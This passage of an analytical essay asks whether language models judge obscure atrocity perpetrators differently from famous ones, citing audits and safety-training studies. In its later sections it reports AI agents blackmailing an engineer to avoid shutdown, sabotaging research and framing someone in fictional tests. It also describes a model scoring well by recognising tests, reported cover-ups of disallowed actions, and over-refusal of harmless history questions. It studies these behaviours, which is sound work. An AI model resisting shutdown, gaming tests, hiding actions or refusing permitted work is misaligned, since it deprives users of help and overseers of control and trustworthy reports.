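The audit supports the second premise in part, because it shows that a model's judgement depends partly on what it associates with a name. But the premise was about missing knowledge, whereas the text in the audit contained everything the models needed, and their associations with the name interfered. Those associations may not have included any facts about the person, since a link between the name and the words "far right" could be enough.

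### What this could mean for an obscure name

If famous names distort a model's judgement, obscure names may distort it less, because the model has few associations with someone who rarely appears in its training data. When a user or a web search supplies the facts, the model may judge an obscure person more on their actions than it would a famous one. No published study has tested this inference.

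A simple model makes it more precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a language model labels a person's conduct as criminal, and suppose that

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = x + b$$

where $x$ is the strength of the evidence in the text and $b$ is the pull of the name, also called a prior. Suppose $b$ is 1 for an infamous person, 0 for an unknown one and −1 for an admired one. With strong evidence ($x = 3$) and weak evidence ($x = 0.5$), the probabilities are:

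| Person | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Infamous | 98% | 82% |
| Unknown | 95% | 62% |
| Admired | 88% | 38% |

If this picture is roughly right, a model would still label an infamous perpetrator more harshly than an unknown one who did the same thing, so an auditor would find a difference by fame. That difference would not show that the model judges obscure people badly, because the evidence would support the unknown man's label and the extra harshness towards the infamous man would come from his reputation.

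The name also matters more when the evidence is weak. A model would condemn Gacumbitsi almost as readily as a notorious killer if it had a full court judgment to read, but its answers about the two men could differ a great deal if it had only one vague news report. Searches for obscure people are more likely to turn up the vague report.

The inference could fail if an obscure name carries associations. A model that has never read about a man may still connect his name with a country, an ethnic group or a religion. In the audit, Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277 and countries of the Global South −0.053. These associations with countries may not carry over to people's names. If they do, a model would start with a less favourable view of an unknown Rwandan than of an unknown Swede, and could condemn the Rwandan too readily whether he was innocent or guilty.

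The audit provides little evidence about obscure people, because Elbouanani and colleagues chose politicians whom news articles mentioned often, and even the least known had a public profile. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and not commercial systems such as GPT or Gemini. The models labelled single sentences and wrote no biographies, and the effect of a name might be stronger or weaker in longer documents.

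The artificial sentences are a smaller concern. When the researchers repeated the test with real news articles, social media posts and similar texts, the scores closely matched those from the artificial sentences, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.98 for one large Llama model.

### Repetition and human judgement

People also hear about some crimes far more often than others, and psychologists have studied how this affects moral condemnation. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) ran five experiments with 3,939 participants, who rated wrongdoing by companies. The participants had already read about some of the wrongdoing repeatedly, from three different sources.

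Brady and Effron expected repetition to have two opposite effects. It dulls people's emotional reaction, which makes them condemn the act less. But hearing about an act from many sources also signals that it is infamous, which makes them condemn it more. In three of the experiments the dulling effect was stronger, and participants judged the familiar wrongdoing less harshly. In another, the researchers told participants that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions. In that experiment, repetition did not reduce condemnation, although it still dulled the emotional reaction.

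The dulling effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing. After 15 days, the participants rated the wrongdoing in these headlines as less unethical than wrongdoing they had not seen before, and they found the repeated headlines more believable.

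A person who hears about Nyarubuye for the first time may therefore doubt the story more than a familiar one, but be more shocked if they believe it. A language model has no obvious equivalent of a dulled emotional reaction. Its training text repeats Hitler's crimes along with condemnation of them, which is closer to the million negative reactions than to simple repetition. Fame would then tend to make a model's judgement harsher, whereas repetition alone made the participants' judgement milder. The comparison is loose, because these experiments dealt with wrongdoing by companies, such as harming animals, and with exposure over days instead of decades.

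## What audits of better-known and lesser-known atrocities found

No direct comparison of famous and obscure perpetrators is available, so the closest evidence comes from audits of atrocities, a few of which also asked about named people. The audits tested models from 2023 to 2026, and newer versions have since replaced most of them.

### Four atrocities in five languages

Ulloa and colleagues made the most direct comparison, covering the Holocaust, the Rwandan genocide, the Holodomor (the 1932–33 famine in Soviet Ukraine) and the killings in Cambodia under Khmer Rouge rule (1975–79). For each atrocity, they wrote nine yes-or-no questions about deniers' claims, such as whether greedy peasants caused the Holodomor.

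In November 2024 the researchers put the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B, in English and in one other language per atrocity. Two of the Cambodian questions had a second Khmer version, because Khmer has both a standard and a derogatory word for the Vietnamese. Each model had to answer yes or no and justify its answer.

Of the 370 answers, 37 were wrong: 2 about the Holodomor, 5 about the Holocaust, 10 about Rwanda and 20 about Cambodia. Ulloa and colleagues conclude that models are generally accurate about widely documented events and more prone to repeat denialist claims about underrepresented ones. But the errors look different when split by language. The Rwanda figures below are reconstructed from the individual errors they describe.

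| Atrocity | Wrong in English | Other language | Wrong in other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 1 of 45 | Ukrainian | 1 of 45 |
| Holocaust | 2 of 45 | German | 3 of 45 |
| Rwanda | 5 of 45 | French | 5 of 45 |
| Cambodia | 2 of 45 | Khmer | 18 of 55 |

In English, the models made two errors about the Holocaust and two about Cambodia, so the overall gap between those atrocities comes mostly from errors in Khmer. The models made five English errors about Rwanda, but four came from one question about Théoneste Bagosora's conviction. Without that question, they made one error about Rwanda, the same number as for the fourth atrocity.

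Mixtral accounts for some of the errors in Khmer, a language it could barely answer in. It left some answers blank, and once replied "Angkor Wat", the name of a temple, when asked whether the Vietnamese had perpetrated the genocide. If all 11 of its Khmer answers were counted as wrong, the other four models made 7 errors in 44 Khmer answers, or 16%, still well above their rate in English. When Ulloa and colleagues repeated the test in March 2025, Mixtral correctly answered six Khmer prompts it had previously got wrong. Few other answers changed.

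Khmer makes up only about 0.12% of web content, and this shortage of text may explain some of the remaining Khmer errors. But the models made only one mistake in Ukrainian, which makes up just 0.44%. The slant of the available text probably matters too. Some Khmer answers blamed the Vietnamese for the genocide or described the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes. Ulloa and colleagues trace such claims to Cambodian nationalist and opposition politics and to the Khmer Rouge themselves. The researchers did not ask about the Holocaust in Khmer, so their results cannot show whether models do worse in Khmer on all history or only on Cambodia's.

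Fame may still make a difference even though the English scores were equal. With two errors in 45 answers, the true error rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 15%. Some of the errors are also debatable. Gemini, answering in German, called an estimate of 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp slightly too high because the exact figure was 78,000, but that figure is itself one historian's estimate.

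The printed answer key gives "No" as the right answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although the paper notes that the Khmer Rouge tribunal found that they did. If the audit used this key, at least four of the five models were marked correct in English for denying an established genocide. A misprint seems likelier, because the paper elsewhere criticises models for overlooking the tribunal's finding. The question accounts for 15 of the 100 Cambodian answers, so the mistake would matter if it affected the scoring.

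A model could also do well on this format with little knowledge. The printed key gave "no" as the right answer to 27 of the 36 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 75%. One question was whether the Khmer Rouge regime would have been a good idea overall if a few minor things had not gone wrong. A model can answer "no" knowing only that the regime killed people on a vast scale. The English scores therefore fit the rival expectation that models apply general principles to less famous cases, but they show little about how well models recall those cases.

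### Death tolls that change with the language

An older experiment shows how a model can confuse a little-reported event with a better-known one. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. The death tolls it gave were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

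Claims to have no information about the strike were also more common in the attacker's language, appearing in 50 answers in Hebrew and 52 in Turkish, compared with seven in Arabic and none in Kurdish. Some Turkish answers to questions about a Turkish attack on Kurds instead described how the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, had killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave.

The higher figures appear to be the false ones. Steinert and Kazenwadel checked Arabic news reports of the Israeli strikes and found that the death tolls matched those in an academic database, while GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were well above both. They think the model could not connect a strike with its own death toll and gave figures from attacks with more coverage instead.

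The wording of the answers also differed by language. When Steinert and Kazenwadel asked more generally what had happened in the Israeli strikes, the Arabic answers mentioned children being killed six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often. A smaller test of GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, found that the death tolls differed in the same direction.

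Newer chatbots still give different answers in different languages. A January 2026 study by the Policy Genome project found that the language of a question affected how likely chatbots were to include disinformation or propaganda in answers about Russia's war in Ukraine (reported by Euronews, 2026). That war attracts far more deliberate propaganda than most past massacres, so the effect may be smaller for an obscure perpetrator.

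### Little-known massacres and little-covered countries

There is also some evidence that accuracy falls for less famous events when the language stays the same. In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) studied chatbots' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. In September 2023 they asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat (now Copilot) and Google Bard (now Gemini) 74 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two people compared the 666 answers with reference answers based on the work of Western and Ukrainian experts.

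About 70% of the English answers from Bard and ChatGPT to general questions about the Holocaust in Ukraine were right. Answers about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, were also usually right. Accuracy was lower for the pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in the town of Liubar. All these killings were part of the same genocide, in the same country and year, which rules out many of the usual explanations other than fame.

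Other explanations remain. General questions are often easier than questions about a specific day in one town. The role of Ukrainian nationalists in the Lviv pogrom is also disputed, so the chatbots' training text probably contained conflicting accounts of it. Liubar is a better example of an obscure event, but the 74 questions covered several atrocities, so there were few about each. The researchers also asked each chatbot each question only once per language.

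Answers about atrocities against Ukrainians were the least accurate. ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers to these questions in Ukrainian, although it did substantially better in other languages. Across all questions, no chatbot fully agreed with the reference in more than about half of its answers in any language. Today's models would presumably do much better, so the ranking of the results is more informative than the scores themselves.

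In a larger and more international test, *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested historical events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one based on distortions promoted by governments or political movements. They then used a language model to turn each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post.

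Five small or medium-sized models answered, and three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The share of answers judged not to be closer ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4.1-mini at 11.5%.

Seven countries supply 84% of the events. The last row of the table is an average calculated from the published rates for all the others.

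| Country or group | Events | Answers not closer to the factual account |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 50 | 38.4% |
| North Korea | 40 | 22.1% |
| Philippines | 30 | 19.9% |
| China | 100 | 17.8% |
| Japan | 50 | 15.6% |
| Russia and the Soviet Union | 76 | 12.2% |
| Germany | 75 | 11.4% |
| 38 other countries and regions | 79 | 14.6% |

Models did badly on some countries that get little coverage, but not all. Guinea's rate is more than three times Germany's, which looks like a long-tail effect. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a lack of good English-language sources may be one reason for such differences. But the rate in the last row, which also covers countries that get little coverage, is lower than Japan's. The rate was below 4% for Guatemala, East Timor and Bangladesh, and the two Cambodian events had almost the same rate as the German ones.

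The choice of events may explain this. Anyone picking one or two events from a country will probably take the best known, whereas a list of 50 from Guinea must include many that few foreigners have heard of. If so, the results still fit a long-tail effect, but one that depends on how well known the event is rather than on the country. Ortu and colleagues did not measure how well known each event was, so their figures cannot confirm this.

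The events in Guinea may also differ in kind. The published example concerns President Ahmed Sékou Touré's cultural policy, which he claimed had united the nation. A model might be more likely to repeat a government's account of a cultural policy than a government's denial of a massacre. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, which are more likely to contain mistakes where sources are scarce.

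### Softened answers and moral statements

Outright denial was rare in answers to neutral requests. Of the answers that were not closer to the factual account, only 0.8% to 4.2%, depending on the model, presented the revisionist version as true. More often the models left out or softened the worst facts, or treated both versions as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues' example of softening is a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict". The invented answer about Gacumbitsi, which used the word "unrest", would also count as softening.

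Some of the failures came from missing knowledge rather than mild wording. One request was for a museum label about a serious industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym. The model instead invented a dam burst that swept away villages and killed hundreds of people.

The kind of request also mattered. Social media posts, museum labels, speeches and debate arguments produced the most failures, while fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters produced the fewest. Length may be part of the reason, since an 80-word museum label leaves little room to describe what happened. A user who asks for a one-line description of an obscure commander may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks for a full biography. The published softening scores are broken down by model, not by country, so they do not show whether models soften obscure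 events more.

Caveats, which are easier to count than softening, were not more common in answers about better-known atrocities. Makhortykh and colleagues looked for strongly negative words such as "horrific", calls to remember the victims, and phrases such as "dark chapter in history". Bard and Bing Chat were particularly unlikely to include any of these in answers to general questions about the Holocaust, but Bard included them in more than 80% of its English answers about particular massacres of Poles, which are far less well known.

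How often the chatbots moralised varied greatly by language and by chatbot. Bard moralised about a quarter as often in Russian when it answered the same questions about Poles. More than 60% of Bing Chat's answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians contained a moral statement, but none of its answers in English did. ChatGPT moralised in all of its English answers on that subject, although both chatbots ran on models from the same OpenAI family.

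This is evidence against the idea that chatbots condemn famous atrocities more often. It is weak evidence about whether their judgements are sound, because an answer could contain the word "tragic" and still blame the wrong people. The types of question may also explain part of the pattern, since a chatbot can answer a question about the number of Holocaust victims in Ukraine with a figure but has more reason to describe the killing when asked about one massacre.

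### Answers about named people

Ulloa and colleagues named three perpetrators in their questions: Joseph Stalin, Pol Pot and Bagosora. All ten answers on whether Stalin knew of the famine in Ukraine were correct, but only two answers about Bagosora were, from GPT-4o in English and Claude in French.

The paper reports that six of eight answers about Bagosora were wrong. But five models answering in two languages give ten answers, and the overall total of 37 errors also implies that eight of ten were wrong. Six of eight would fit a test of four models.

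The question about Bagosora was much harder, so the large difference in results may not reflect fame. Ulloa and colleagues described him as the man many consider the mastermind of the genocide, then asked whether the Rwanda tribunal had convicted him of conspiracy to commit genocide. The tribunal convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity, but not of conspiracy. Ulloa and colleagues call the question "something of a trick question". A fairer comparison would be to ask whether the Nuremberg judges convicted Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, of conspiracy. The judges acquitted him of that charge and convicted him of others.

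The errors about Bagosora were also too harsh, as one would expect if the models guessed the verdict from his connection with the genocide. A good answer would state that he was convicted of genocide but not of conspiracy. The distinction matters because some people cite the missing conspiracy conviction as evidence that nobody planned the genocide.

In 2023, Bard made the opposite error about Stepan Bandera and produced a false account in his favour. According to that account, he personally rejected Nazi ideas and was arrested in July 1941 for declining to fight the Soviet Union. The Germans actually detained him after his movement proclaimed a Ukrainian state without their permission. Bandera is well known, so obscurity is unlikely to explain the error.

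Newer models also make mistakes about well-known perpetrators. *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026) reports a test of nine chatbots on the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which the far-right extremist Anders Breivik killed 77 people. The chatbots answered 208 prompts, half in English and half in Norwegian, and their pass rates ranged from 64% to 96%. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and a Llama 3.3 model did worst.

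The chatbots mostly got the basic facts right. The more distinctive failure was rejecting a conspiracy theory and then crediting the "legitimate concerns" behind it in the same answer. Several models also accepted or failed to correct a false claim that Breivik had no ties to a political party.

Many of the prompts contained traps, so the pass rates do not show how often an ordinary question about Breivik gets a bad answer. The two companies behind the test work on disinformation and extremism, and they have not released the full data. The scores from their two AI graders differed by as much as 17 percentage points. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that answers about famous perpetrators are nearly perfect. A 75% pass rate on questions about obscure perpetrators would be far below a 96% rate for famous ones, but above a 64% rate.

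How users phrase a request can matter more than how well known the person is. Ratko Mladić is the Bosnian Serb general whom a United Nations tribunal convicted of genocide in Srebrenica. Detektor (2025), a Bosnian news outlet, found that AI tools said he was not a hero when asked directly, but would write a school essay on his "heroic role" there if asked to.

Ortu and colleagues found the same willingness on a larger scale. When requests explicitly asked for the revisionist version of an event, between 80.7% and 96.9% of answers, depending on the model, were no closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. Some developers would not count all of these answers as failures. OpenAI's published rules, for example, allow a model to write an argument in favour of Stalin. The study reports these rates by model but not by country, so it does not show whether models comply more readily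 when the event is obscure.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) is the audit that comes closest to asking models a plain question about a person. It uses descriptions that Buyl and colleagues had collected by asking models to "Tell me about" political figures. Noels, Bied and colleagues reran the prompts for one version of Gemini with its normal safety filters. The resulting dataset has 156,486 answers about 2,371 people, from 14 models dating from 2024, in up to six languages.

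Another model checked whether each answer mentioned crimes such as genocide or war crimes. If an accusation of a particular crime appeared in the answers of at least 80% of the models, Noels and colleagues counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. For example, at least one crime met this threshold for 310 people born in a group of developed countries. GPT-4o left out one or more of those crimes for 9% of these people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit more, but they also gave shorter answers.

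This method works for well-known people but would miss most omissions about obscure ones. The audit records omissions only for crimes that at least 80% of the models mention, which means at least 12 of 14. Suppose each model independently has a 95% chance of mentioning a famous man's massacre and a 50% chance of mentioning an obscure man's. The famous man's massacre would reach the threshold about 97% of the time, and the obscure man's less than 1% of the time. The audit would therefore almost never record an omission about the obscure man, even though half the models, on average, would leave out his massacre.

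Noels and colleagues also used Buyl and colleagues' selection of prominent people, and they excluded the 8.8% of answers that did not match the person. Their results therefore cannot show whether models omit crimes more often for lesser-known people like Gacumbitsi.

### Why events are a poor guide to people

The clearest finding about events is that models' answers depend on the language of the question. Weaker evidence suggests that models are less accurate about little-known massacres. None of these audits shows that models judge such massacres more mildly once they have the facts right.

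A famous event can have obscure perpetrators. Paul Blobel commanded the SS unit that carried out much of the shooting at Babyn Yar, but far fewer people have heard of him than of the massacre. A model could describe the massacre accurately and still know little about him. Makhortykh and colleagues asked about the identities of perpetrators, but they report accuracy by atrocity and not by type of question, so their results do not show whether models know less about perpetrators than about events.

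Questions about events also contain more information than questions about people. "Did the Khmer Rouge commit genocide?" contains the group, the alleged crime and a strong hint about the subject, while "Who was Paul Blobel?" contains only a name and leaves the model to supply the rest. Giordano and Razniewski found that models covered about three times as many of the facts about events as about people, which suggests that the extra information makes a large difference.

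Models could also judge obscure wrongdoers more reliably than famous ones. Deniers have written a great deal about the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide, and some of it is in the training text. Hardly anyone denies the crimes of an obscure wrongdoer, so the training text may contain fewer lies about him as well as fewer facts, unless his supporters wrote most of what exists.

False accusation is also mostly a problem with questions about individuals. An audit of atrocities checks what a model states about killings that took place, so the model rarely has a chance to accuse an innocent person of an invented crime.

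## Whether safety training reaches beyond well-known cases

The argument's third premise is that safety training does not make up for weak recall, because the training used well-known cases. How much this matters depends on what a model learns from those cases.

### Two accounts of what the training teaches

On one account, a model learns to respond to cues. Training on conversations about Hitler and the Holocaust teaches it to condemn when those names or similar words come up, and the effect fades as the subject gets less familiar. On the rival account, a model learns principles from the examples, such as not accusing anyone without evidence, and can apply them to people the examples never mentioned.

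The first account's prediction for obscure perpetrators depends on whether the cue is a name or a word. If a model condemns in response to names, it will describe Gacumbitsi too mildly even when it recalls everything he did. If it responds to words such as "genocide" and "massacre", his obscurity hardly matters, since the court papers about him are full of them, but the model would go wrong with sources that avoid such words. The organisers of the killings in Rwanda often called the killing "work", so the model might report without comment that a mayor had told residents to start work.

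| What the model learned | Obscure perpetrator, deeds recalled | Obscure perpetrator, deeds not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to names | Accurate but too mild | No judgement, and perhaps a harmless invented biography |
| Responses to words | Clear judgement if the facts come in strong words | Perhaps a condemnation, because the question mentions a genocide |
| Principles | Same judgement as for a famous person who did the same | A statement that the model lacks reliable information |

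When a model lacks the facts, the accounts differ over whether it will hold back.

A short calculation shows what the bolder reading of the premise needs. Suppose a model always judges soundly when a familiar cue is present. Let $q$ be the share of obscure perpetrators whose recalled deeds include such a cue, and $g$ the share of the others whom the model judges soundly anyway. If famous perpetrators always come with a cue, the drop in sound judgements from famous to obscure is

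$$(1-q)(1-g)$$

When $g$ is 0.5, the drop is 5 percentage points if $q$ is 0.9 and 35 points if $q$ is 0.3. Training that carries over poorly would therefore cause only a small drop if texts describe the crimes of obscure perpetrators in the same plain words as the crimes of famous ones.

Researchers have varied the situation, the wording, the language and the moral character of the people involved, but not how famous those people are. Their results therefore apply to obscure wrongdoers only by analogy, some more closely than others.

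### Advice that changed behaviour elsewhere

The most detailed evidence that moral training carries over comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional tests, Claude models acting as agents had used unethical means to reach their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

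| Further training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of such examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the tests, yet the rate fell by only seven points. Examples that explained why the behaviour was right lowered the rate far more.

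The last row is the surprising one. In these conversations the user faced the dilemma, and the model only gave advice. The training looked quite unlike the tests, but it worked as well as 28 times as much training on similar dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. (The researchers' opening summary gives the result of the advice training as zero, but the detailed figures imply about 1%.)

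The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude produced it by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting step, the model trained on the advice misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less than with no further training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably. Although neither was about blackmail, together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment. In tests on a smaller class of model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

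These results favour the principle account, at least for training designed to teach principles. Going from advising a user to resisting temptation oneself seems a larger step than going from condemning one mass murderer to condemning another, so a model that can manage the first should be able to manage the second. But a step that looks small to a person may not be small for a language model, and the tests measured what models did, not how they described anyone. The results support the inference that moral training can reach unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that the training behind any given chatbot reaches unfamiliar perpetrators. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their methods may work differently at other companies, and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

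A closer analogy would be a model that learns to avoid one kind of wrong answer and then faces new questions of the same kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report such results for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had AI agents devise training methods for one failure at a time and scored each method on several public tests. The best methods also reduced the failure on a test the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on.

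Training against a test thus carried over here, although it had not in Kutasov and colleagues' work. Using several tests at once may be part of the reason, because a method that suits only one test's wording will do badly on the rest. By analogy, training examples about several atrocities should carry over to an obscure massacre better than the same number of examples about the Holocaust.

### Where the training runs out

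Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation of the original failure that bears directly on obscure people. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation well enough. Most of the safety training for that generation of Claude models consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail tests involved using tools on a fictional company's behalf. In those tests, the models apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction.

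In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a different, randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The rate was still high with the name Claude, so the training's effect depended only partly on the name. This is weak evidence that models condemn people based on their names, because the name belonged to the AI itself and not to a person under discussion.

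If the explanation is right, a model whose training covers an obscure perpetrator too thinly will copy the tone of whatever text about him was in its training data. The model could then treat two equally obscure men very differently if a court had written about one and the other's own supporters had written about him.

The danger may be limited, because the gap that caused problems for these models was between chat and tool use. A question about Gacumbitsi introduces a new name, but it is still ordinary chat, which safety training covers most thoroughly.

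Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gives a less favourable view in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out the plans of the team that studies models' inner workings. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". (Alignment training aims to give a model the values its developer intends, and overlaps heavily with safety training.) Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

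This does not contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and found that some carried over well while others barely worked. Lindsey describes a common outcome of such efforts. Together, the two accounts suggest that training can carry over but that nobody should assume it will. Lindsey also writes that Anthropic needs better tools for anticipating how training will shape future models, so even a developer has trouble predicting the result. But Lindsey's update sets out priorities rather than experimental results, and its remark about narrow contexts concerns Claude's character in general. It is a reason to test how models treat obscure perpetrators, but it isn't evidence for any particular result.

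A model can score well on familiar tests and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling its own blackmail tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal pattern behind that recognition, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

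Something similar could affect judgements of perpetrators. "Was Hitler evil?" looks like a question from a safety test, but a request for a few lines about a former mayor of Rusumo does not. A model that answers more carefully when it recognises a test would then do better on famous perpetrators for a reason unrelated to morality. No study has looked for this effect.

### Is current alignment shallow?

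In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that safety training reinforces shallow habits of behaviour and does not teach models principles or give them a real capacity to deliberate about norms. Developers try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. His evidence is that models keep giving way when people exploit the conflicts to get harmful help, for instance by making compliance look helpful. People can also be manipulated, but they are harder to fool because they can notice when two of their principles conflict and reason about which should prevail. Millière thinks models that reason step by step have not solved the problem.

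Most users who ask about an obscure perpetrator are not trying to manipulate anyone, but helpfulness and honesty can still conflict. The AI tools that agreed to write a school essay praising Ratko Mladić put helpfulness ahead of honesty. A model might do this more readily for an obscure man, because it would have learned fewer facts that contradict the praise. This point extends Millière's argument, which does not concern fame.

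The best reply is that resisting a determined attacker is much harder than judging soundly in ordinary use. A habit that fails under attack may still apply to a very wide range of cases. A clever propagandist could persuade someone to excuse a massacre, yet that person might still condemn every massacre they read about, however little known. Vulnerability to attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's judgement depends on familiar names.

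Kutasov and colleagues' results strengthen this reply. Training examples that included ethical reasons worked better than examples without them, and training a model to advise users changed what it did when it faced temptation itself. Neither result would be expected if training could only reinforce surface habits. In one published transcript, a model that had received the advice training lists five options and rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. Millière could answer that a model can imitate written deliberation as easily as any other text. That may be true, but a user asking about Gacumbitsi needs the model to judge an unfamiliar case correctly, whether or not it really deliberates.

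Some alignment researchers are also more positive about existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger gave his overall impression that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", although he remained very worried about future ones. A year later, Lindsey described notable incidents of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other systems, including cyber exploits directed at real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Neither account is enough to tell how evenly a model treats the people it describes.

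Inconsistency in simple moral logic is a more direct sign of shallowness. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of inferences such as the step from "you must do this" to "you may do this". Even the best models were often inconsistent. They also showed content effects, which psychologists have found in people too. The subject of an argument affected how well the models judged its logic, even when its form stayed the same.

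Given that "ordering a massacre is a grave crime" and "this man ordered a massacre", a model that applied principles perfectly would conclude that the man committed a grave crime, whoever he was. Content effects give some reason to doubt that models are this consistent. However, those effects concern formal inferences, and judging a massacre to be a crime takes very little logic. The findings also don't show whether any inconsistency would favor famous or obscure people.

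### Words that trigger a refusal

The clearest evidence that safety training can make models react to words rather than meaning comes from their refusals of harmless questions. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous at first glance, including 25 questions about historical events. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the prompts and partly refused another 22%, including some of the history questions. Röttger and colleagues suspected that the models had become too sensitive to particular words, such as "kill", and paid too little attention to what the user meant.

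Llama 2 is very old, and developers have worked on the problem since. OR-Bench, a much larger test that Cui and colleagues published in 2024, covered 32 models. Later versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refused far fewer harmless prompts than the first version. But models better at refusing harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that many still could not separate the two reliably.

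Röttger and colleagues found that safety training can make a model respond to particular words rather than to the plain meaning of a question, as the cue account predicts. They did not compare well-known events with obscure ones. If this still happens, strong words in a question could lead a model to condemn an obscure perpetrator who never appeared in its training data, or to refuse to answer. "Who organised the killings at the church?" is obviously a question about history when the church is famous, but a model that does not recognise the church has less evidence of that.

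Instruction tuning also seems to leave some surface associations in place. It reduced the effect of politicians' names on models' judgements by only about a fifth.

### Moral answers in several languages

Translating a question changes every word but keeps its moral content, so it is another way to test whether a model relies on principles or on cues. Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025), in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, wrote 500 questions in English and machine-translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Five models answered in at most fifty words. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded English translations of the answers, giving each a 1, 3 or 5.

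Every model did well on general moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to lie to the authorities to protect others. Average grades ranged from 4.49 for Llama 4 Scout to 4.99 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An average of 4.49 could mean that about three quarters of the answers got a 5 and the rest a 3. Grades were much lower and varied more between models on disguised requests for harmful help. In one group of these requests, GPT-5 averaged 4.73 and Gemini 1.98.

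The principle account would predict the high moral grades, since few developers can have written as many moral examples in Swahili as in English. But the questions stated the moral issue openly and named no perpetrator, so a model needed no facts to answer them. A model that answers a general question about lying well may still fail to recognise a crime in a biography that gives little detail. When asked about atrocities, models made far more errors in Khmer than in English, which suggests that moral answers transfer between languages more easily than facts do.

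Models handled the disguised requests better in Hindi and Swahili, the two languages that Basu and colleagues class as having little training text, than in the other languages. This result fits the cue account better. The researchers attribute it to models detecting harmful words and refusing in those two languages, but following the misleading context in languages with more training text. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with their conclusion that safeguards reliable in English often fail to transfer to other languages.

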